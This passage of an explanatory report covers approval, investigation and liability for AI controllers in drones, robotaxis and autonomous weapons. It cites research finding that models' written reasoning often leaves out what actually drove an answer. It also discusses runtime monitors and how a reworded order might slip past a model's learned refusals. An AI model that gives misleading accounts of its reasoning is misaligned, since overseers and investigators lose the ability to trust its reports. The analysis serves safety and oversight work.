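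Under the proposed Part 108, the manufacturer's declaration would cover the design it tested, so a retrained network would probably need the relevant tests again. DLA Piper reports that drone companies have asked the FAA for a simpler path into Part 108 for operators with proven safety records. That seems fair for a conventional autopilot, but for a learned one the FAA would have to establish which version of the model was in use when the operator built its record.

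An operator planning either kind of application should speak to the authority before choosing the model. EASA recommends early, non-binding technical exchanges, and advises authorities to ask about the system's function, limits, human role, data and monitoring before discussing a detailed approval route. If the model's supplier will not provide the information needed to answer the question about data, the integrator can still give the model a smaller role, which is much cheaper before the drone has been built around that model.

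## Approving military and armed systems

Most of the law that governs the delivery drone and the robotaxi stops applying when armed forces use the same machines. The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's basic aviation regulation excludes aircraft on military missions and requires governments only to have due regard for its safety objectives. If an army buys the delivery drone to carry medicine to a field hospital, it doesn't need authorisation from the civil aviation authority, even though the language model may misread orders as often as before. The military's own aviation authority decides what evidence to ask for. If the army later arms the drone, it must also comply with the law of war and its own weapons policy.

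### Legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, requires a state to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons, usually in private, and no outside body checks the result. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy also requires a legal review.

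The reviewers start from rules that also bind commanders. The main ones require armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions to protect civilians (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

The law sets no acceptable error rate, and the effect of an error depends on where the army uses the weapon. Suppose a recognition system identifies every military vehicle but also mistakes one civilian vehicle in 200 for a military one. In an area with one civilian vehicle for each military one, about 0.5% of the vehicles it flags are civilian. In a city with 100 civilian vehicles for each military one, the share is

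$$\frac{100 \times 0.005}{1 + 100 \times 0.005} \approx 33\%.$$

The same system could pass a review for use in one place and fail a review for use in another, so the review has to state where the army may use it.

A generative model adds a second difficulty because reviewers judge a weapon by its intended use, and a system that accepts orders in ordinary language can be put to a new use with each order. The developer would have to define which kinds of order the system accepts, much as a robotaxi company defines its operational design domain (ODD), and conventional software would have to reject the rest.

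### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both must be designed to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

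The directive doesn't define "appropriate" or require a person to approve each use of force. It also doesn't "prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", the Pentagon official Michael Horowitz told reporters in 2023, according to Breaking Defense. Other governments use different terms. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes British policy as requiring "appropriate human oversight", and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in a joint statement in September 2025. An engineer can't tell from either phrase how much time a person needs to think.

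Tests must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will "function as anticipated" in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. The weapon must also complete each engagement within the time, area and other limits the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request the operator's input.

Most autonomous weapons need a senior review before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Some supervised systems that defend bases or vehicles against incoming attacks are exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive review for urgent military need.

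The directive covers only weapons, so it excludes the drone that carries medicine and, on a narrow reading, a program that only recommends targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American think tank CSIS, objects that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, prefers updating the existing definitions. If programs that only recommend targets are excluded, a developer could avoid the senior review by describing a language model as an adviser, even if operators accept nearly all its advice.

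### The order to rewrite the directive

As of March 2026, the directive had last changed in January 2023 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a developer can plan around the 2023 text but shouldn't assume it will still apply at the fielding review.

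A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary to warn that a rapid rewrite could create risks for American and allied forces, and to ask how the department would reduce them if it compressed testing or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to protect part of the old text. Its draft defence bill for 2027 would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A law would be harder to change than a directive, but the phrase would be just as vague.

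The Pentagon has also revised its doctrine on choosing targets. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says an unannounced April version describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, because the official was describing current practice. Such a future system would probably count as autonomous under the directive, though the doctrine itself does not approve any weapon.

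Approval is already getting faster for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should complete reviews of these weapons within ten days of receiving the required information. The military services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. For a system that uses machine learning, that rule is safe only if new model weights count as a material change until tests show otherwise.

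### When the order is in ordinary language

Suppose a commander tells an armed vehicle to guard a bridge until dark and stay on this side of the river. A language model turns the order into a task, and other software carries it out. The vehicle could follow the task perfectly and still do something the commander never meant. "Functions as anticipated" therefore has to cover how the model interprets the order as well as how the vehicle drives.

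The commander's expectations aren't written down, so testers need a substitute. They could give each test order to several officers, have them independently write down what they expect, and compare the model's task with their answers. A task that differs from what the officers agree on is an error. The model should ask for clarification when the officers disagree, because the order is then ambiguous. Testers should also count unnecessary questions, because an operator who gets too many will start confirming them without reading them.

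If the model reads 3,000 test orders without an error, the $3/n$ rule shows, at 95% confidence, that it misreads at most one order in 1,000. A headquarters that issues 50 orders a day could still have a misreading every 20 days on average. This limit holds only if the test orders resemble real ones, and officers under fire leave out words, change their minds and use place names that aren't on any map. The rule also assumes that errors happen by chance, but an adversary has reason to cause them.

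The wording of an order can change the weapon's legal category. Under the directive, a particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, so an operator who orders an attack on it has selected the targets. A model of tank is only a class, so if the order names just the model, the machine selects the targets and operates as an autonomous weapon. A system that accepts both kinds of order has both modes and generally needs the senior review. To stay in the semi-autonomous category, a developer would have to use ordinary software to block orders that name only a class, since an AI model that has only learned to refuse such orders may accept one that is worded differently.

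A confirmation step would help show that a person had exercised judgment. The software could display the task in a fixed form, with the area on a map and the end time on a clock, and wait for the commander to accept it. This lets the commander catch a misread order, but it doesn't help if the situation changes after acceptance, for example when refugees start to cross the bridge. The system therefore also needs conditions under which it must stop and request approval again. The better rule in the Air Force thought experiment required an approval rather than the absence of a refusal for the same reason.

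### What to retest after an update

A weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings or targets take it outside the scope of the earlier approval. Smaller changes still need tests to confirm that critical safety features have not deteriorated. Nobody has defined how large a change retraining counts as, either for weapons or for the robotaxi's software, so the developer has to measure the retrained system's behaviour.

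If an officer needs five minutes for each order, repeating all 3,000 from scratch would take 250 hours. The developer can instead run both versions on all the orders and have officers review only those where the versions differ. If they differ on 2% of the orders, officers would have 60 to review, which would take five hours. The comparison misses errors that both versions share, so the developer should add new orders each time, especially ones resembling the failure that prompted the update.

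Testers must also identify any new "operating states" and examine the weapon's behaviour in each. This suits a conventional program, which might have states for waiting, moving, holding and returning, but nobody can list a language model's internal states in this way. The developer can, however, define the operating states in ordinary software and limit the model to requesting a change from one to another. Retraining the model then adds no new states, although it may change how often and in what circumstances the model requests a change.

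The directive also requires proof that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming conflicts with thorough retesting, which is needed because a quick round of training can fix one fault and cause another. A restriction outside the model, such as rejecting the type of order that caused the trouble, is much quicker to test and can stay in place until the new version is ready.

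### Limits of place and time

Software outside the model can enforce limits of place and time. In the notation of the mission constraints, with $A$ the permitted area and $t_{\text{end}}$ the end of the mission, the rule is

$$G\,(\text{force} \rightarrow \text{approved} \wedge \text{location} \in A \wedge t \le t_{\text{end}}),$$

where the location has to include the place where the force would take effect as well as the vehicle's own position. A runtime monitor needs no language to check this. It must refuse when it has no trustworthy position, because jamming is normal in war and the directive requires the weapon to stop or ask when it can't keep its limits.

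The monitor enforces whatever limits it receives, even if the language model misread the commander's order when setting them. "This side of the river" depends on where the commander is standing, and "dark" could mean sunset or the end of twilight half an hour later. If the model chooses the wrong bank, the monitor will keep the vehicle on that side. The commander should therefore set the area and the end time directly, and the model should not be able to change them.

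Distinction and proportionality can't be expressed in such a formula. A soldier who surrenders stays in the same place and may look much the same to a camera, but attacking him becomes illegal. Proportionality requires someone to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, which have no common unit. A monitor can block attacks on a hospital with a known address, but it can't determine whether an attack nearby would be excessive. A person has to make that decision, with enough time and information to reject the machine's proposal. Cummings doubts that people can do this reliably under pressure, which is part of her case for prohibition.

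### Development, contracts and combat

There is little public evidence about military programmes, and much of it concerns autonomy in general. The clearest sign of interest in generative controllers is a prize competition that the Pentagon opened in January 2026 for software that lets commanders direct groups of drones in plain language. According to NDTV, the Pentagon also says it is building a network of AI agents for commanders, but its stated purpose is to provide information faster. Neither announcement shows that a generative controller has passed a senior review.

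KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials on ten of more than 300 military AI projects. Four said their requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Even if the ten were a random sample, the share of projects without a known monitoring plan could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The directive requires a monitoring regime before an autonomous weapon is fielded, so officials would have to know the plan by the second review.

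Military purchasing is about to speed up. The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a 30 September memorandum that prepares an autonomous warfare command by October 2027 and a purchasing process built around rapid testing and fielding. In December, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported further guidance from the project's leaders. These plans don't specify generative models, but they increase the pressure on anyone who has to test one.

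Reports from combat contain even less information about the models involved. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, mentions concerns about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. A News cautions that public information doesn't always establish how involved people were in a particular attack. Counting such attacks as combat experience with generative controllers would be a mistake.

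### Developers' usage terms

A company that supplies a model may forbid some uses in its contract. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted to be free to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons.

Since June, NSPM-11 has required agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as applying to companies that "wish to limit how the government uses their products". The text is narrower, since a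 written restriction doesn't enable a supplier to switch the system off, whereas hosting the model on its own servers does.

The government's argument is strong where a supplier could cut off a model during an operation, because soldiers would be in danger and a company isn't accountable to voters. It is weaker against a restriction that both sides accepted before signing. The directive's tests should be able to settle Anthropic's claim about reliability. If the model fails them, the Pentagon shouldn't field it, whatever the contract allows. But if an official waives the senior review, the supplier's terms could be one of the few restrictions left.

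The memorandum's ban on unapproved modifications also improves safety, because it stops a supplier from replacing the tested version without notice. Refusals the supplier has trained into the model are harder to classify. A refusal mid-mission could count as preventing the system's use, so testers need to find such refusals beforehand and agree with the supplier on which to keep.

### The UN talks

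Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so one country can block a decision. The treaty's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that a group of government experts instead has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding.

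About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Khaama Press, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), a Ukrainian report, lists Ukraine among the countries that supported or were open to a protocol, even though it is at war. Diplomats said some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report.

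Supporters of a treaty argue that machines can't make the judgments the law requires and that using them for this makes it unclear who is responsible. The UN human rights office adds that armed groups and criminals could get such weapons. Opponents can answer that humanitarian law already applies to every weapon. NSPM-11 contains two more arguments for military AI, that it can enable more precise operations with less harm to civilians and that rivals are developing it with little regard for human oversight. The precision argument depends on evidence about particular systems, and so far there is hardly any for generative controllers. If rivals are doing this, a country has a reason to want a treaty that binds them too, but it may not want to sign before they do.

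The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on unpredictable weapons could affect generative controllers more than most other control systems, but negotiators would have to decide how to measure predictability. No large language model would qualify as predictable if engineers had to be able to explain every output, but some might if the test were a low measured error rate within enforced limits.

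InfoCom reports that some observers and former officers say states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. In October, 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee supported a resolution that called for negotiating an instrument. A separate treaty would not need every country's consent, but it would bind only those that joined, and the largest developers of these weapons could stay out.

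## Recording, reporting and investigating a failure

After a crash, the operator has to get help to anyone who is hurt, keep the vehicle from moving again and preserve the record of what its controller did. Preserving that record requires preparation long before the crash, because nobody can recover camera images the vehicle never stored.

### What a replay needs

Investigators replay a decision by running the same model on the same input and checking whether it produces the same output. Suppose the robotaxi pulls away from a crossing while somebody with a pushchair is still on it. Investigators can replay that decision only if the integrator saved the records in the table, all timed by the same clock.

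| Record | What it helps investigators find out |
|---|---|
| Sensor input, including the preceding seconds | Whether the person was visible |
| Text instructions from the operator, passenger and remote staff | Whether anyone's words prompted the car to move |
| Exact model version, map and sensor calibration | Whether they are testing the right system |
| Sampling settings, including the random seed | Whether the action was typical or an unlucky draw |
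| Proposed action, with any alternatives and written reasoning | Whether the model had a safer candidate |
| The monitor's verdict and any correction | Whether the monitor missed the danger or added to it |
| Executed steering, braking and speed | Whether the car carried out the command |

Most of this takes little space. If the model proposes 16 paths of 64 waypoints ten times a second, and each waypoint takes two four-byte numbers, the paths need

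$$16 \times 64 \times 2 \times 4 \times 10 \approx 82{,}000 \text{ bytes per second},$$

or about 300 megabytes an hour. Camera images are much bigger. At an assumed 25 megabytes a second for all the cameras, two minutes take 3 gigabytes and an hour takes 90. The integrator can therefore keep the decisions for every trip but overwrite the images every few minutes, unless a crash, hard braking or a monitor intervention triggers a permanent copy. Compression can alter an image enough to change the model's output, so the integrator should check beforehand that the stored images reproduce the original decisions.

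The delivery drone's language model may run in a supplier's data centre. The operator can save the order and the plan, but if the supplier later withdraws the version of the model that made the plan, nobody can replay the decision. The contract should require the supplier to keep that version available.

### What existing recorders store

An ordinary event data recorder stores speed, braking and similar measurements for a few seconds around an impact. It can show whether a robotaxi braked, but it does not store images, instructions or model outputs. A sudden change in speed usually triggers it, so it may not record a collision with a pedestrian and will not record the robotaxi driving past a stopped school bus.

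UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, also requires a recorder for automated driving. It logs the software version and when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over or began an emergency manoeuvre. This can establish whether a person or the system was driving, but it provides little information about why the system acted. Regulation 185 requires a recorder too, and GlobalAutoRegs lists data storage among the subjects for the second phase of work. A separate group plans to propose in April 2027 what event recorders should store, what should trigger them and how the data should survive a crash.

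American investigators already ask for far more than these recorders hold. In its school-bus investigation, NHTSA used *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to demand that Waymo provide the software version for each incident and video from at least 30 seconds before each possible violation to 30 seconds after it. Waymo had to show the video alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions of other road users' movements. NHTSA also wanted a brief explanation of each decision, footage of any remote assistance, and a list of relevant software changes since March 2020. Failure to answer can bring a fine of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

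An end-to-end network may never calculate a separate prediction for each road user, so its maker may have none to hand over. NHTSA asks for extra views of perception and planning if the video doesn't fully explain the behaviour, but a single network may not have those as separate stages either. Investigators would then have to rely mostly on replays to explain the behaviour.

### Reporting deadlines

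Reporting deadlines usually run from when the company learns of the event. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies with automated vehicles to report crashes. The table gives the deadlines in the order's June 2025 amendment and in the other main rules.

| Rule | Event | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Standing General Order, serious crashes | Somebody dies or goes to hospital, the car hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or an airbag opens | 5 days |
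| Standing General Order, other crashes of automated vehicles | Damage probably exceeds $1,000 | 15th of the next month |
| California's rule for test vehicles before the 2026 changes | Any collision with injury or damage | 10 days |
| US Part 107, small drones | Serious injury, loss of consciousness, or over $500 of damage to other property | 10 days |
| EU Regulation 376/2014, aviation | A reportable safety occurrence | 72 hours |

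When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, according to NHTSA's *Investigation*. The child had run out from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries.

California's 2026 rules require broader data reporting, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. They also let officials close an area during an emergency, and a company whose cars enter the closed area may lose its permit. Regulation 185, which is not yet in force, will require reports of significant safety events.

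The Standing General Order doesn't require a report when a robotaxi illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, and NHTSA opened its investigation because of a media report. A drone flight through the hospital's closed airspace could also go unnoticed if no helicopter was near. The operator's own log should therefore flag every violation, whether or not it must be reported to an authority.

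### Cruise, October 2023

The best-known reporting failure involved Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard but ran over her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over. The car dragged her about 6 metres, at up to 12 kilometres an hour, before stopping again with her underneath.

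Pulling over is often a sensible fallback after a minor bump, but here it caused a second set of injuries. The draft UN requirement to stay put after a collision, which American carmakers have questioned, would have prohibited pulling over.

Cruise's employees knew about the dragging when they met regulators the next day. They tried to play the full video but had trouble with the internet connection, and they did not describe the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its written crash reports to NHTSA. On 24 October California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented their safety. According to a paper from the California State Assembly, Cruise lost both its deployment permit and its driverless testing permit.

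Cruise later paid $112,500 to settle with the state's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to NHTSA. It also admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. These payments were small for a company of its size, and losing its permits did far more damage. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

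In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and made a narrow change to the collision-detection software so that the car would stay still after this kind of crash. Published accounts attribute the failure to how the software classified the impact and to its failure to track a person under the car. They don't attribute it to a generative model. The case is still relevant to generative controllers because the fallback acted on a false description of the scene. A robotaxi's fallback would do the same if it relied on an incorrect description of a collision from a vision-language-action (VLA) model.

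### Finding a cause when no line of code is wrong

An earlier Cruise crash, in March 2023, was easier to explain. One of the company's cars hit the back of an articulated bus. Cummings writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* that Cruise blamed a model that estimated the position of the bus's rear from the dimensions of a normal bus. The model also rejected lidar data that had detected the bus correctly. Engineers could compare the estimate with the lidar reading because they were separate numbers. An end-to-end network may not contain either one in a form that people can read.

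Investigators can still experiment on the network. For the robotaxi at the crossing, they would first replay the moment with the recorded seed. If the car moves again, they would try 100 other seeds to see whether the action was typical. They would then change one thing at a time and repeat the 100 runs. The results below are invented.

| Change to the recorded input | Runs in which the car pulls away |
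|---|---|
| None | 94 |
| Delete the passenger's "we're late, please hurry" | 92 |
| Remove a litter bin beside the road | 93 |
| Remove the pushchair but leave the person | 5 |
| Remove the glare of the low sun | 8 |

The passenger's words made almost no difference. Removing either the pushchair or the glare nearly always kept the car still, so the failure seems to depend on both. The litter bin is a control, because editing an image can itself change the model's output.

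Changing one input at a time can also hide a cause. If the pushchair and the glare were each enough to make the car pull away, removing only one would change nothing, and neither would appear to be a cause. Investigators therefore have to test pairs of inputs too. They also need to look further back than the last frame. If the car was going too fast ten seconds before a crash, even a perfect decision in the last half-second may not have prevented it. Only a closed-loop simulation can show whether a different action would have helped.

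Next they can search the training data. The model's internal representation of the scene lets software find the most similar recordings, and perhaps only nine of 40,000 crossings include a pushchair in low sun. To estimate how much a particular recording $z$ contributed, Koh and Liang (2017) proposed influence functions in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*:

$$I(z) = -\,\nabla L(z_{\text{crash}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z).$$

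Here $L(z_{\text{crash}})$ is the model's error on the crash scene, where the correct action is to wait, $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the model's parameters, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training error. A positive value means that giving $z$ more weight in training would have made the mistake worse, so $z$ may show a driver who pulled away too early.

For a model with billions of parameters, engineers can only approximate $H$, and the estimates may be poor. The formula also ranks only recordings that exist, so it cannot identify a gap in the data, such as too few pushchairs, as the cause of a failure. Retraining with more recordings of pushchairs is the best test of that explanation and also the likely remedy.

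### Written explanations as evidence

The log may contain a sentence generated by the model, such as "crossing clear, proceeding". Experiments on language models give good reason to doubt that such a sentence gives the real cause of a decision. Investigators may be tempted to report it as the cause, particularly when a regulator has asked for a brief explanation of each decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) put hints about the answer into test questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old and neither was driving, so these percentages don't carry over to a robotaxi. The broader finding, that a model can write a fluent explanation that leaves out the reason that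 mattered, is harder to dismiss.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) found that removing the written reasoning from driving models hardly changed their planning scores, whereas removing information about the car's own motion and its route lowered them a lot. The text seems to have had little effect on the path those models planned.

Investigators can test whether the model's text affected the car's path, even if the model was trained to keep the two consistent. They can replace the recorded sentence with "person on crossing, wait" and generate the trajectory again. If the car still pulls away, the sentence wasn't controlling it. If the car waits, the sentence did affect the path, and investigators would still have to find out why the model wrote the original sentence.

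### Waymo's school-bus recall

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed in December, describes an unusually clear fault. Waymo's cars had long had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicted what other road users would do. After that, the system sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a stopped school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

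The feature had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method had another purpose, but together they caused a violation of a traffic rule that protects children. The filing doesn't say whether either used a generative model.

The first known event was on 22 September, shortly after Waymo deployed the release widely. Its engineers found the cause in October, and the company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It decided on a recall on 2 December and filed it on 10 December. NHTSA records 12 related citations and no collisions.

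The violations continued after Waymo said on 5 November that updates were in place. Austin ISD, the city's school district, complained of five more, one of them while a student was still in the road. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, since the rollout lasted until 17 November. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026 that the rollout can't explain. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus.

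The car had stopped correctly and sent the assistant a sensible question, so retraining the driving model might not have prevented this violation. Investigators need to know what the assistant could see on the screen and how long they took to answer. Without a record of the exchange, investigators might have blamed the software.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. The agency said that "a majority of incidents" came after the date of the remedy, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

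Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but this may be less bad than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while almost a year passed between the fix and the query. If there were 20 incidents in the first period and 30 in the second, most would have come after the fix, but the monthly number would have fallen from 10 to fewer than 3. The fleet's mileage and the school holidays would also affect the comparison. The useful figure is violations per encounter with a stopped school bus, and NHTSA asked Waymo for the number of encounters. The public can't calculate this rate because the agency's filing marks the incident totals as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

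The fix may well have removed the fault that Waymo found. It did not make the fleet reliably obey the rule.

### Waymo's construction-zone recalls

In spring 2026 Waymo's cars began to drive into closed freeway construction zones. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists 13 such events. In Phoenix, cars passed ramp-closure signs once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how the cars learned of planned closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The system either did not recognise the zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards.

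Waymo restricted freeway driving again and recalled 3,871 vehicles. By 29 June, all its driverless vehicles had software that recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority as hazards and slowed the vehicle when it detected a possible one. Public freeway service resumed from 30 July, starting in Phoenix, according to SFist's *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (2026).

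This fix failed too. In November, California barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* reports that three cars had entered restricted construction zones in Burlingame on separate occasions. Another had tried to get around a police car that was slowing traffic. Waymo then stopped freeway driving across the United States and filed two more recalls on 19 November. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

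The other recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, and then something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for that recall on 6 November.

Waymo attributes the new freeway entries to unusual circumstances, so the cause may differ from the one in May. A road worker behind the cones faces the same danger in both cases. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events. As with the school buses, the recall filing does not identify a generative model as the source of the fault.

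### Investigations of Tesla

NHTSA has opened at least two defect investigations into Tesla's supervised driving system, which relies heavily on learned networks. One, opened in October 2024, covers about 2.4 million vehicles and followed four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust. In one of those crashes, in November 2023, a car killed a pedestrian. This was before Tesla gave customers the version it describes as end-to-end. The other investigation, opened in October 2025, covers about 2.9 million vehicles and concerns cars running red lights and driving into opposing lanes. In August 2025 NHTSA also began to examine why Tesla had filed some crash reports months late.

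Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes a more recent death, in which a Tesla killed a 71-year-old pedestrian on a California freeway. The driver told police that the car was driving itself under supervision. Dashcam data suggest that the car braked and steered left before the impact. In October police had still not extracted the car's own data to confirm that the system was on. Until they do, nobody can tell whether the crash should count in the learned system's record.

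NHTSA is also auditing how Tesla certified about 1,000 cars that have no steering wheel or pedals. The audit covers compliance with vehicle standards and doesn't examine how the model drives.

### When the remedy is retraining

When a car is recalled for faulty brakes, its owner takes it to a garage. Waymo owns its fleet and had already updated every car when it filed the school-bus recall, so the recall's main effect was to create a public record with dates, vehicle numbers and a description of the fault. A recall can also be filed before the remedy is ready. For its flooded-road recall, Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 while the permanent fix was still in development, according to NHTSA.

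Such a record is harder to interpret when the update is a new set of weights, because the filing can state what the developer wanted the model to learn but not what else changed. Even for the school-bus fix, Waymo says in its public account only that it deployed the update after "successful validation". A useful filing for a retrained controller would give the number of relevant encounters and failures before and after the update, and the results for every other mission constraint.

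Comparing totals isn't enough to find new failures in those results. Suppose the old and new versions each fail 50 of 5,000 test scenes. The new version could have fixed 20 scenes and broken 20 others, and all 20 new failures could involve school buses. The developer has to group the new failures by constraint and investigate each group.

The tests also have to cover behaviour that nobody meant to change. The August release would have needed a test of whether the car waits for a school bus, even though its developers were working on predicting other road users. If an update makes a car leave too early in one encounter out of 50, a set of 100 simulated encounters would miss the fault about 13% of the time, and a set of 300 about 0.2%. Simulations cost little to run, so a developer can test hundreds of traffic rules this way. NHTSA's planned tests of driving behaviour could eventually provide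 a common set. Until then, the agency told Stillman for *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, it will keep handling individual incidents through recalls.

For a fault as specific as this one, the integrator should also consider a rule outside the model. Once the car has stopped for a school bus, the monitor could hold it there until the stop arm is in:

$$G\,(\text{stopped for bus} \wedge \text{arm out} \rightarrow \text{stay stopped}).$$

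The rule still depends on a camera recognising the arm, and it would need an exception for a police officer's orders. But retraining the driving model can't erase the rule, and engineers can test it separately. The integrator would also have to decide whether a remote assistant can override it, since in Austin a single "No" was enough to send the car past the bus.

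## Deciding who is liable when the controller fails

Liability law determines who has to pay for an injury and, in serious cases, whom a court can punish. Some rules make a company pay even if nobody knows the technical cause. A case may involve up to six parties.

| Party | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Model developer | The model's original training and its terms of use |
| Integrator | Fine-tuning, sensors, the monitor and the release of each version |
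| Operator | Where and when the vehicles run, and who watches them |
| Remote supervisor | Answers to the vehicle's questions, and approval of its plans |
| User | Instructions and, in a supervised car, attention to the road |
| Insurer | Nothing about the driving, but it often pays first |

One company can have several of these roles. Waymo, for example, develops its own models, builds them into cars and runs the service. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so someone injured by a remote supervisor's mistake would normally sue the company.

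### What a victim has to prove

To win a negligence claim, a pedestrian hit by a robotaxi has to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused her injury. The model's mistake doesn't prove that the company was careless, because even a careful company's model sometimes makes mistakes. She has to find a human decision behind the mistake, such as releasing a new version without testing it in low sun, and show that the car would have waited for her if the company had decided differently. If the car runs on an end-to-end network, showing this may require replaying the incident and retraining the model, which only the developer can do.

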